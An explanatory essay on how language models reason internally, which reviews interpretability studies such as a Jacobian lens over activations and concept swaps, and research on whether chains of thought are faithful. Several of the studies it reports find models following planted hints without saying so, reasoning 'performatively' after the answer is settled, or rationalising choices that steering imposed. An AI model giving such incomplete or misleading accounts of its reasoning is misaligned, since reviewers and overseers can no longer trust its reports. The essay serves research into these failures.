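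The division by serial depth is therefore real but a matter of degree, because a single pass already contains many successive steps and a chain of thought contains more. Whether a problem needs the chain depends as much on the model as on the problem. The four-layer network can't follow a list of 60 rearrangements in one pass, but the eight-layer one can. If a hospital has found that its language model can't work out a complicated dose without writing down the steps, it has to test this again when it installs the next version.

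## What happens inside the network: automatic and reportable processing

A network's serial depth limits how long a calculation in one forward pass can be, but to find out which calculation the network performs, researchers have to trace it inside the model.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced one such calculation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. They built a stand-in for the network from components that are easier to interpret, then followed which components influenced which others.

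The model reached the answer along two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other dealt only with the last digits and worked like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. A reader checking this explanation would find no error in it, but neither path carries a 1. Descriptions of carrying are common in the text used to train language models, and a model can reproduce them without using the method.

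A single pass can therefore contain intermediate results that are missing from the model's account of what it did. This suggests looking for a more specific division, between results the model can and can't put into words.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, looked for this division. They wanted to find the internal patterns that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

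Each token has a list of activations, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix, W, turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. One could apply W to a list from a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This method, the *logit lens*, works in the last layers but is unreliable in earlier ones, where the network represents the same concept with different numbers. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, first estimates what the remaining layers would usually do to the list:

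1. Choose a layer and a token in some text. Work out how much a tiny change in each of the token's activations would change each activation after the last layer, for that token and for every later one.
2. Express each effect as a slope. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises a final activation by 0.03, the slope is 3. All the slopes together form a matrix, the Jacobian.
3. Average these matrices over many tokens and 1,000 texts.
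4. Multiply the list of activations by the averaged matrix, and the result by W.

In symbols, let h(t) be the list for token t at the chosen layer, and f(t′) the list after the last layer for the same token or a later one, t′. Then:

J = average of ∂f(t′) / ∂h(t)

probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h(t)))

Here norm rescales the list to a standard size, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the ones this pattern of activations tends to make the model write, now or later.

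The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text. For example, strengthening the pattern for "spider" makes the model more likely to write "8" when the question is how many legs a spider has, but not in most other texts. In those texts it still makes the word "spider" more likely to appear at some point, so the average keeps the link to the word and mostly loses the link to the number.

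The lens readings mean little in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, and in the last few they show the token the model is about to write. In between, they often show concepts that appear in neither the input nor the output. In one test, the model had to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As it copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones.

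For each layer, the lens has one pattern, called a *J-lens vector*, for each token in the vocabulary. The *J-space* consists of all sums of a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25. Without this limit, the J-space would include nearly any list of activations, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the list has numbers. As defined, it accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

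### Replacing a spider with an ant

A concept's presence in the J-space doesn't show that the model uses it, so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped concepts. If a list of activations consists of 5 units of the "spider" vector, 1 unit of the "ant" vector and a remainder unrelated to either, the swap changes it to 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and leaves the remainder alone.

In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the sentence nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed its answer from 8 to 6.

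They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The swap changed the model's most likely answer to the one that fits the replacement in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These figures are success rates for the swap, not the models' accuracy on such questions.

Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that the model represents the animal first and uses it to find the number. If the first swap had changed the answer directly, because the "spider" vector contains some of the vector for "8" and the "ant" vector some of "6", both swaps should have worked in the same layers.

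In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers whether a model might answer a two-step question in one step. When a model completes "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", it might find "French" and "capital city" in parallel and add them together to get Paris, instead of going from champagne to France and then to Paris. Nanda thinks this is unlikely, mainly because of the difference in timing. However, when Nanda repeated the test on another developer's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer were about equally effective on some prompts, so models may sometimes answer such questions in one step.

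Arithmetic gives clearer evidence of successive steps. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and had it answer immediately. In the lens, 21 first ranked top about 71% of the way through the network, 42 followed a little later, and the answer, 49, ranked top only in the final layers. Changing the activations at these depths confirmed that the model used the results in this order. Claude can do one calculation along parallel paths and another step by step, both within a single pass.

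### The J-space and everything else

The network represents a concept such as China with much more than its J-lens vector. To find out which part matters for reasoning, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging the activations over various prompts that implied the concept and subtracting the average for all the concepts. They then split each probe into a J-space component, which typically made up 10% to 15% of the probe, and the rest. These are the results of swapping each part in 90 two-step questions.

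| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer followed |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| J-space component of the probe | 61% |
| Rest of the probe | 28% |
| Rest of the probe, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The last row explains most of the 28%. Changing the rest of the probe can cause later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, which changes the answer. When the researchers prevented later layers from writing it there, the effect nearly disappeared.

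The gap was larger when the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-space component brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. This result is less surprising, because the lens selects patterns for their effect on what the model writes. Its definition doesn't require the same patterns to carry the intermediate steps of a calculation.

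### One piece of information, two routes

The best evidence for two internal routes comes from tasks that use the same information in different ways. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage that never named the language. The model then had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages. While the model processed the question, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French".

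Another experiment used text with lines of roughly equal length. To continue such text, a model has to track the number of characters to start each new line in the right place. Here the swap replaced every number in the forties with one in the sixties.

| Task | Is the information in the J-space? | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Name a famous author in the language | Yes | Gabriel García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
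| Continue the passage | Yes | None: the model still writes Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | None: the model still finds it |
| State the length of a line | Yes | 46 becomes 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | F becomes S |
| Continue the text and break the line | No | None: the line breaks in the same place |

The results were similar across eight passages in the language experiment and eleven in the line-length experiment. The model depends on the J-space when it has to report the information or use it for something unusual, but it uses the same information without the J-space when it merely continues the text.

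"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the language tasks, including those in which the swap made no difference. Someone who saw "Spanish" in the J-space and concluded that it made the model continue in Spanish would be mistaken. In the other experiment, the count was missing from the J-space during the task for which the model normally needs it. It was most prominent when the model had to work out the number's first letter, even though the model never wrote the number down.

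A further experiment is closer to what psychologists mean by overriding an intuition. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who had suggested tests of this kind to Anthropic, describe it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* and in the invited responses. The model read a passage that strongly implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked for the implied country. When asked for a different country, however, the model wrongly named France about five times as often. It evidently needed this representation to avoid the obvious answer but not to give it.

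### Taking the J-space away

If the J-space carries silent reasoning in general, a model should reason worse without it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors for every token, over a range of layers. They spared the vectors for any token the unaltered model was about to write, so that the removal would not simply prevent the model from saying the answer. When they did this over the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The removal changed the model's predictions on ordinary text much less.

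They then gave the altered model fourteen tasks. It did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, telling positive reviews from negative ones, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. But it did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, summarising, translating, answering trivia questions and writing sonnets.

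In its summary for general readers, Anthropic describes the altered model as having "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". This oversimplifies the results. For instance, some multiple-choice exam questions require more thought than a trivia question, and people who speak two languages well often translate simple sentences without deliberating.

The form of the answer distinguishes the impaired tasks from the others at least as well as the need for reasoning does. In every task where performance held up, the model only had to choose from a few options or copy something from a passage. Most of the impaired tasks required it to produce its own words. Removing patterns that the researchers had selected for their connection to words might directly interfere with producing them, even though the researchers left the patterns for the most likely next tokens in place.

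Gurnee and colleagues admit that it isn't always obvious which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that one could define automatic processing in a language model as processing that doesn't need it. The claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would then be true by definition. It is informative about the model only if there is another way to identify automatic tasks, and for many tasks there isn't.

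One result connects the J-space to written reasoning. The altered model solved far more of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers think the written steps replace steps that the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. If so, silent and written reasoning are partly interchangeable, as we would expect if they perform the same function.

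### A workspace, a stream or a set

The study's title refers to *global workspace* theory, a theory of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain consists largely of specialised processes that work in parallel and without awareness, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that all these processes can read. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of the theory, welcome the J-space as a close analogue. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

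Claude's differences from the brain are more informative than its similarities about whether reasoning is separate from intuition. Dehaene and Naccache's theory predicts that particular cells, with long connections across the brain, serve the workspace. The J-space has no components of its own, because the same activations carry both its contents and everything else. Reasoning and automatic processing can therefore take different routes through the same parts of Claude.

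The J-space also resembles the working memory that Evans and Stanovich use to define Type 2 thinking, since it holds only a little at a time. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, but many stand for related words. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were in the J-space at any point, and usually just one or two in any single layer. Most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. But a person who loses track of an item may be unable to recover it, whereas a transformer can still access the activations for any earlier token, so it depends less on keeping items in the J-space.

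The human brain tends to register a faint stimulus either fully or not at all, an effect Dehaene and Naccache call ignition. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar effect by blending the input numbers for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From the layer where the J-space becomes meaningful, they were close to those for one country or the other.

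This sharp switch doesn't mark the beginning of deliberation, though it may look like the all-or-nothing event that Dewey proposed as a possible boundary between two types of thinking. The switch occurred in a sentence that requires no reasoning, and it determined which country the model represented, not how the model then processed it.

Some of the invited commentators doubt that the J-space is a single thing. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, separate three claims of increasing strength:

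- Some representations in the model are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effect it has.
- The stream has the structure of a global workspace, including specialised modules that all receive its contents.

Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence for the first claim strong but are not yet convinced of the others. They imagine, for example, that some representations are accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little connection between them. The lens would detect both, because both make certain words more likely. It would also tend to detect patterns with unusually wide effects in the network, whether or not they had anything else in common.

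Some evidence suggests shared machinery. Certain attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another, copy J-space patterns more strongly and faithfully than other patterns. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off the top 1% of these heads, the share of trials in which the model reported a concept they had planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads did not reduce it. Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive but inconclusive, since the measurements are averages and each head may carry only fragments of the J-space. We can't say whether Claude has one route for silent reasoning or many separate routes that happen to involve reportable concepts until someone finds out how information gets into the J-space.

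### Replication and the limits of the lens

Nanda reports that he and his colleagues replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. The replication is valuable because nearly all the original results concern Anthropic's models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect, and because Nanda works for a competitor. He is convinced that language models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives some access to it, but he is less sure that all the details will hold for other models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also describes reproducing a small example on an open model.

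The lens has one vector for each token, so it can't directly identify a concept that takes several tokens to write. "Prompt injection", a trick in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. Other concepts may not show up at all. The lens also produces an unstructured list, so if the list contains "dog", "man" and "bite", the reader can't tell who bit whom.

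Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping one concept could change the answers to different questions about it, such as a country's capital, language and continent. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a way that the lens doesn't capture. The same uncertainty applies to 36 + 59, so the model's failure to describe the two paths in that calculation doesn't show that they lie outside the J-space.

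Reading with the lens may also be more reliable than intervening with it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that in another open model, Minerva-7B, erasing the pattern for a false statement made the response worse in 3 of 25 cases. It concludes that the lens is mainly useful for reading. Nanda expects the same, because an imprecise vector removes only part of a concept and disturbs other things. This is a concern because the main evidence that the J-space carries reasoning comes from interventions. But random damage is unlikely to explain the successful swaps, since it might well stop the model from answering 8 but would rarely make it answer 6, the number of legs on an ant.

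The lens may also measure something narrower than "what the model is ready to say". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) mentions a later analysis in which most of the measured effect concerns text that follows soon after. A concept that the model could report only much later, or only in response to an unusual question, might therefore be hard to detect with the lens.

Several of the clearest results also come from small samples, such as the eight Spanish-style passages and the eleven texts with counted lines. The differences between tasks were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but samples this small can't show how many other tasks follow the same pattern.

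### Other lines between recall and reasoning

Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for a boundary between recall and reasoning without using the lens. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they compared each model's average activations on questions that mostly need reasoning with its average on questions that mostly need memory. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and where the activations fall along it indicates which kind of question the model is answering. Shifting the activations along this direction changed how well the models answered.

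In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a model's errors increase when its weights change slightly in various directions. Changing weights that serve many different texts increases errors a great deal on average, while changing those that store one memorised passage has very little effect on other texts. When they removed the parts of the weights with the least average effect, the model recited much less memorised text. It also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but remained about as good at logical reasoning and at using facts supplied in the prompt.

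We can compare these boundaries by asking where each one puts the same kind of task.

| Task | J-space ablation | Hong and colleagues' direction | Merullo and colleagues' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Depends on the test: multiple choice survives, trivia questions suffer | Memory | Suffers along with memorised text |
| Arithmetic | School problems suffer if the model answers directly | School problems count as reasoning | Suffers along with memorised text |

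The boundaries don't coincide, since arithmetic belongs with reasoning in one study and with memorised text in another. This is partly because "arithmetic" covers different things. To solve a school maths problem, a model has to decide which numbers to add, which may be reasoning even if the addition itself is closer to recall. In the addition of 36 and 59, one step worked like looking up 6 + 9 in a table, so memorised sums and memorised passages may rely on similar weights.

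The methods also measure different things. A direction in the activations can indicate what kind of question a model has received without encoding any of the steps towards the answer. A set of weights can be necessary for both silent and written calculations. Because the studies used different models, we can't determine from this comparison how far the boundaries would overlap within a single model.

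### What training for reasoning adds

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller internal difference than one might expect between reasoning models and the base models they are made from. They identified the kinds of step that reasoning models take, such as setting up a calculation or checking a result, and looked for patterns of activations that would make a base model take the same steps. They then used the reasoning model only to decide when to switch on each pattern in the base model.

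In the best result, this combination closed 91% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model on mathematics problems. It left the base model's weights unchanged and required intervention on only about 12% of the tokens. This suggests that training mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, though mathematics problems may not be representative of everything reasoning models do.

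The J-space fits this account, because Gurnee and colleagues also found it in a base model. Further training changed its contents, for example by adding the assistant's reactions to what a user had written. A reasoning model therefore doesn't need a new internal route for reasoning. It may use the same route more often and write down more of the results.

### Steps that a model could state but doesn't

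When Claude answers "8" to the question about the web-spinning animal, it first represents an intermediate result, "spider", and the answer depends on it. This counts as a short piece of reasoning, because Claude could have put that result into words. It looks like intuition to the user only because there are no written steps to check.

Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. To get 6, the model has to apply learned information about legs to whichever animal is represented there. An association between webs, legs and the number 8 might produce the original answer, but it would not produce 6 after the replacement. The steps of a written chain of reasoning can have the same causal role, but the chain can be much longer, and a reader can follow it without access to the model's activations.

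In the hospital's case, the lens might show "inflammation" in the middle layers before the model writes "meningitis". That would be a reason to suspect that the model had worked out the diagnosis from the symptoms. But the concept might not have affected the diagnosis, since "Spanish" was just as visible in tasks where it made no difference to the output. To find out, someone would have to swap "inflammation" for another concept and see whether the diagnosis changed.

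## Whether the written reasoning produces the decision

A language model can write its reasons before its answer without needing them to reach it. Suppose the hospital's model writes a paragraph about the fever, the stiff neck and the pain in bright light, and then gives its diagnosis of meningitis. The paragraph may have played any of these roles:

- **It computed the answer.** The model had no settled diagnosis until it wrote down the findings and combined them.
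- **It reported an answer already reached.** The model recognised meningitis from the findings before it wrote anything, and then listed the findings that had led it there.
- **It justified an answer reached on other grounds.** The referral letter said "probable meningitis", the model followed the letter, and it then listed findings that fit.

The model's written reasoning could be identical in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, someone has to either cut the chain of thought short and make the model answer at once, or change the patient's notes and run the model again.

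| Intervention | If the chain computes | If it reports | If it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force an answer before the chain is finished | The answer often changes | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same |
| Remove the findings that the chain cites from the notes | The answer changes | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |
| Remove something the chain doesn't mention, such as the letter | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same | The answer changes |

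The same written reasoning can produce one part of a decision and only justify another. For example, a model might use it to calculate the dose of an antibiotic but only to justify the choice of antibiotic. Models also pick their tokens partly at random, so a single changed answer may be due to chance, and each test needs repeating.

### Steps that compute the answer

On hard mathematics problems, a model often can't give the answer until it has written out the steps. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step changes the model's chance of reaching the right answer. They cut a chain of reasoning off at some point, had the model continue from there 128 times, and calculated the share of continuations that reached the right answer, which they call the *potential* of the partial chain. If the potential is 10% before a step and 70%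 after it, the step got the model past something it usually fails at. If the potential stays the same, the step may still be necessary, because a model might do a long multiplication correctly every time but still have to write it out.

Their example of a decisive step is the identity n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)². Anyone who knows it can find the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1 in a few seconds, because it equals 28² + 3 × 28 + 1 = 869. Without the identity, they would have to multiply the four numbers, add 1, and take the square root of 755,161.

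On problems from the AIME 2024 competition, between 36% and 62% of the successful chains contained such a jump in potential, depending on the model. The potential also sometimes fell when a model took an approach that led nowhere. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the older models, 20% of the successful chains had almost no potential until the very end. Bachmann and colleagues attribute these almost entirely to lucky guesses, meaning that the written steps didn't produce the correct answer. Qwen3-32B produced no such chains.

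Bachmann and colleagues gave a weaker model the first 20% of a stronger model's written reasoning, and it began to solve problems it had previously failed. The weaker model received only text from the stronger one, so the help must have come from the text's content.

### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought leaves out the real grounds for an answer by adding a hint to the question, confirming that it changes the model's answer, and checking whether the hint appears in the chain. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues did this with prompts that favoured a particular answer, for instance by attributing it to an expert. The models often followed the suggestion and rarely mentioned it in their explanations.

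Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with reasoning models and six kinds of hint. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer. In the same study, after reinforcement learning increased a model's use of hints, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

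Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, most of them newer. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as an influence if the model switched to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning in the chain of thought depended on the hint. By this measure, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

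These figures don't show that newer models explain themselves more fully. DeepSeek-R1 was in both experiments, and its rate was 74.8% in Young's and 39% in Chen's. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: his hints were more explicit, his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement, and the model may have changed since the earlier test.

The type of hint made a large difference. The last column below gives the results of a second procedure, which searched each chain for telltale phrases and, if it found none, asked a panel of three language models about the chain.

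| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
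| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. The sixth hint contained no text and only moved the wrong answer to position A. Models switched in 186 of the 5,976 runs with this hint, or about 3%. If models switch to a given wrong answer by accident nearly that often, more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row could be accidents, and in those cases failing to mention the hint would not be an omission. Accidental switches would hardly affect the last row.

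### What counts as acknowledging a hint

The two procedures in the table classified the same chains, but their acknowledgment rates for the professor hint differ by 43 percentage points. The procedure with phrases and a panel counted 883 chains as acknowledging the hint that Claude did not, and Claude counted two that the other procedure did not. A chain can mention the professor's view and then argue for the answer on seemingly independent grounds. The phrase search counts that mention as acknowledgment, while Claude was instructed to look for dependence on the professor's view.

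In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) adds the phrase search on its own as another measure. The three measures give overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% on the same 10,276 chains. They also rank the models differently. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with the phrase search and panel but seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. A published faithfulness figure therefore means little unless readers know the procedure behind it, and comparing figures from studies that used different procedures is even less informative.

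Results also depend on which part of the output one reads. Young searched the chain and the final answer separately for keywords, and found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and 0%. He suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but a final answer to a multiple-choice question may also be too short to include one. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that when the professor's opinion influenced the answer, models mentioned it in both places in 58.8% of cases, only in the chain in 38.7%, and in neither in 2.4%. By this count it is the most openly acknowledged hint, whereas Claude ranked it second from the bottom.

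The label "sycophancy" adds to the confusion. Young uses it for the professor's opinion, but *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) separates appeals to authority from cues about what would please the user. Models acknowledged the appeals to authority 71.8% of the time, but the cues about the user only 43.6%. When asked afterwards, they confirmed seeing the cues about the user in 89.1% of cases, so they had usually noticed the ones they didn't mention.

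### When a hint works through the steps

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a model's written steps can still affect its answer when they leave out a hint, and that hint tests wrongly count incomplete chains as unfaithful. A forward pass combines too many influences for any short text to list. A hint such as a professor's opinion might lead the model to consider an argument it would otherwise have missed, and that argument might then change its answer.

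Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result. In three small models, at least 80% of the chains did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. When they replaced each of these same chains with three dots, the answer changed for more than 20% of them in many settings, and for 60% in one. They also adjusted the model's weights to make it unlearn a single written step, then checked whether it gave a different answer without any chain. At least half of the chains from Llama-3.2-3B that they could evaluate contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

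These tests also give conflicting results. Gemma-3-4b did comparatively well on the three dots test and poorly on unlearning, while Llama-3.2-3B did well on unlearning. The results can differ because the first test measures whether the model uses the text in its context, and the second measures whether that text matches something stored in its weights.

The most informative test for the present question measures how much of a hint's influence goes through the chain. The researchers had each model write one chain with the hint and one without it, and then mixed the questions and chains. Let p be the probability the model gives to the hinted answer:

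direct effect = p(question with hint, original chain) − p(original question, original chain)

indirect effect = p(original question, chain written with the hint) − p(original question, original chain)

Suppose p is 10% with the original question and chain. If adding the hint to the question while keeping the original chain raises p to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If keeping the original question and inserting the other chain raises p to 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points, even though neither the question nor the inserted chain mentions the hint.

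When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama-3-8B on two of the sets and smaller for Gemma on two. When the hint was an answer key in the data attached to the question, the direct effect was usually larger, as expected if the model reads off the answer and then writes reasoning to fit it. In one larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, the chains of thought it wrote when given such a key made the hinted answer less likely.

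So a chain that omits the hint can still help produce the answer, but it can also mislead a reviewer. If the referral letter led the hospital's model to write down the stiff neck and ignore a recent neck injury, the written findings did raise the probability of meningitis, but the reviewer still wouldn't know why the model chose them.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains for the same question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains would mention the hint. With 16 chains and the professor's opinion as the hint, the estimate reached almost 90% for Gemma but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. They take the increase as a sign that the models often use a hint without happening to mention it. However, if each chain had an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 81% of the time, but someone who had only the chain that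 came with a particular decision would find no mention of the hint in nine cases out of ten.

Their automatic judge was also weak. Only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it identified only 31% of all the chains that mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the tests with dots and unlearning on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

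### Writing on after the answer is settled

Hint experiments look for grounds that the chain omits. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked instead for the point at which the model had its answer. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, and tried to predict each model's final answer from the beginning of its chain in three ways:

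- A probe read the answer from the model's activations. It combined information from all the tokens so far, because simpler probes that read one token did little better than chance.
- The researchers interrupted the chain and made the model choose an option.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial chain and named the answer it indicated, or said that it didn't indicate one yet.

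On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, but Gemini often couldn't identify the answer until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on MMLU *performative*, meaning that the model keeps writing as if it were still working out an answer it already has.

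They summarised the gap as the difference in how steeply each method's accuracy rose over a chain. If the probe's accuracy goes from 85% to 95% and Gemini's from 35% to 95%, the slopes are about 0.1 and 0.6, and the difference is 0.5. If both rise at the same rate, the difference is 0, even if one method is always more accurate.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
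|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very clear for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS, which evidently reached some of the harder answers early too. The forced answers are the stronger evidence, because they show that the model could answer without the rest of the chain. Gemini's task also contributed to the gap, because Gemini could decline to answer, so its responses measured what the chain had stated. A person who has recognised the capital of Australia might likewise go through the other options before giving the answer.

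Some of the writing described as "performative" is still informative. When a model backtracked or announced a sudden realisation, the probe's reading had almost always shifted considerably somewhere in the same chain. These passages therefore tended to accompany real changes in the likely answer, though not reliably at the same point in the text. The researchers also stopped the model once the probe predicted its answer with high confidence, which saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy.

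We also can't tell from an early answer what the model based it on. A model that settles on meningitis in its first sentence may have recognised the symptoms or followed the letter, and we could only find out which by changing the notes.

### Decisions before the first written word

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for decisions even earlier, before the model had written anything. Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B had to decide whether to call a tool available in the prompt, such as a search engine or a calculator. A probe read this choice from the activations just before the first token of the chain of thought. It scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.95 in three. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so 0.5 is chance. The early reading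 agreed with a reading at the end of the chain more than 80% of the time.

To test whether the information affected the model's choices, the researchers averaged the activations before tool calls and subtracted the average for cases without a tool call. They then steered the model by adding or subtracting the resulting direction while it ran. According to the abstract, this reversed 7% to 79% of the choices, depending on the model and test set, though the full results include rates as low as 2% for the weakest steering. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

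The chains of thought often changed to fit the new choice. In one example, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen normally responded that it couldn't play music. When steered towards using a tool, it generated reasoning that the user might want the song, that the volume control was the available function, and that the correct action was therefore to set the volume to 100.

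This is a clear case of a chain supporting a choice without mentioning what caused it. But the researchers kept steering while the model wrote, so the result doesn't show that the choice is normally final before the chain begins. The steering may have affected the steps, the final choice, or both. Qwen was easier to steer when it wrote a chain than when it didn't, which suggests that some of the effect went through the written reasoning. The high probe scores are also less surprising when the prompt makes the decision obvious. If a prompt lists no tools, for example, a probe could predict that the model won't call one just by detecting the empty list.

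### What a probe may be reading instead

A probe that finds an answer partway through the written reasoning may have detected only the word the model is about to write. Suppose the hospital's model writes "influenza would also explain the fever" before it diagnoses meningitis. Just before "influenza", its activations must contain the information it needs to write that word, whatever diagnosis it eventually gives.

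Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested whether a model's final answer can be read from its activations before the model writes it. They used puzzles in which the model considers several candidates, and chose points at which Qwen3.5-4B was about to name a wrong candidate and hadn't yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate and another to predict the final answer. The first was right 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%), and the second 22.1% of the time (chance was 18.6%). The final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it, with a probe's accuracy rising from 18% sixteen tokens before the answer to 86% one token before.

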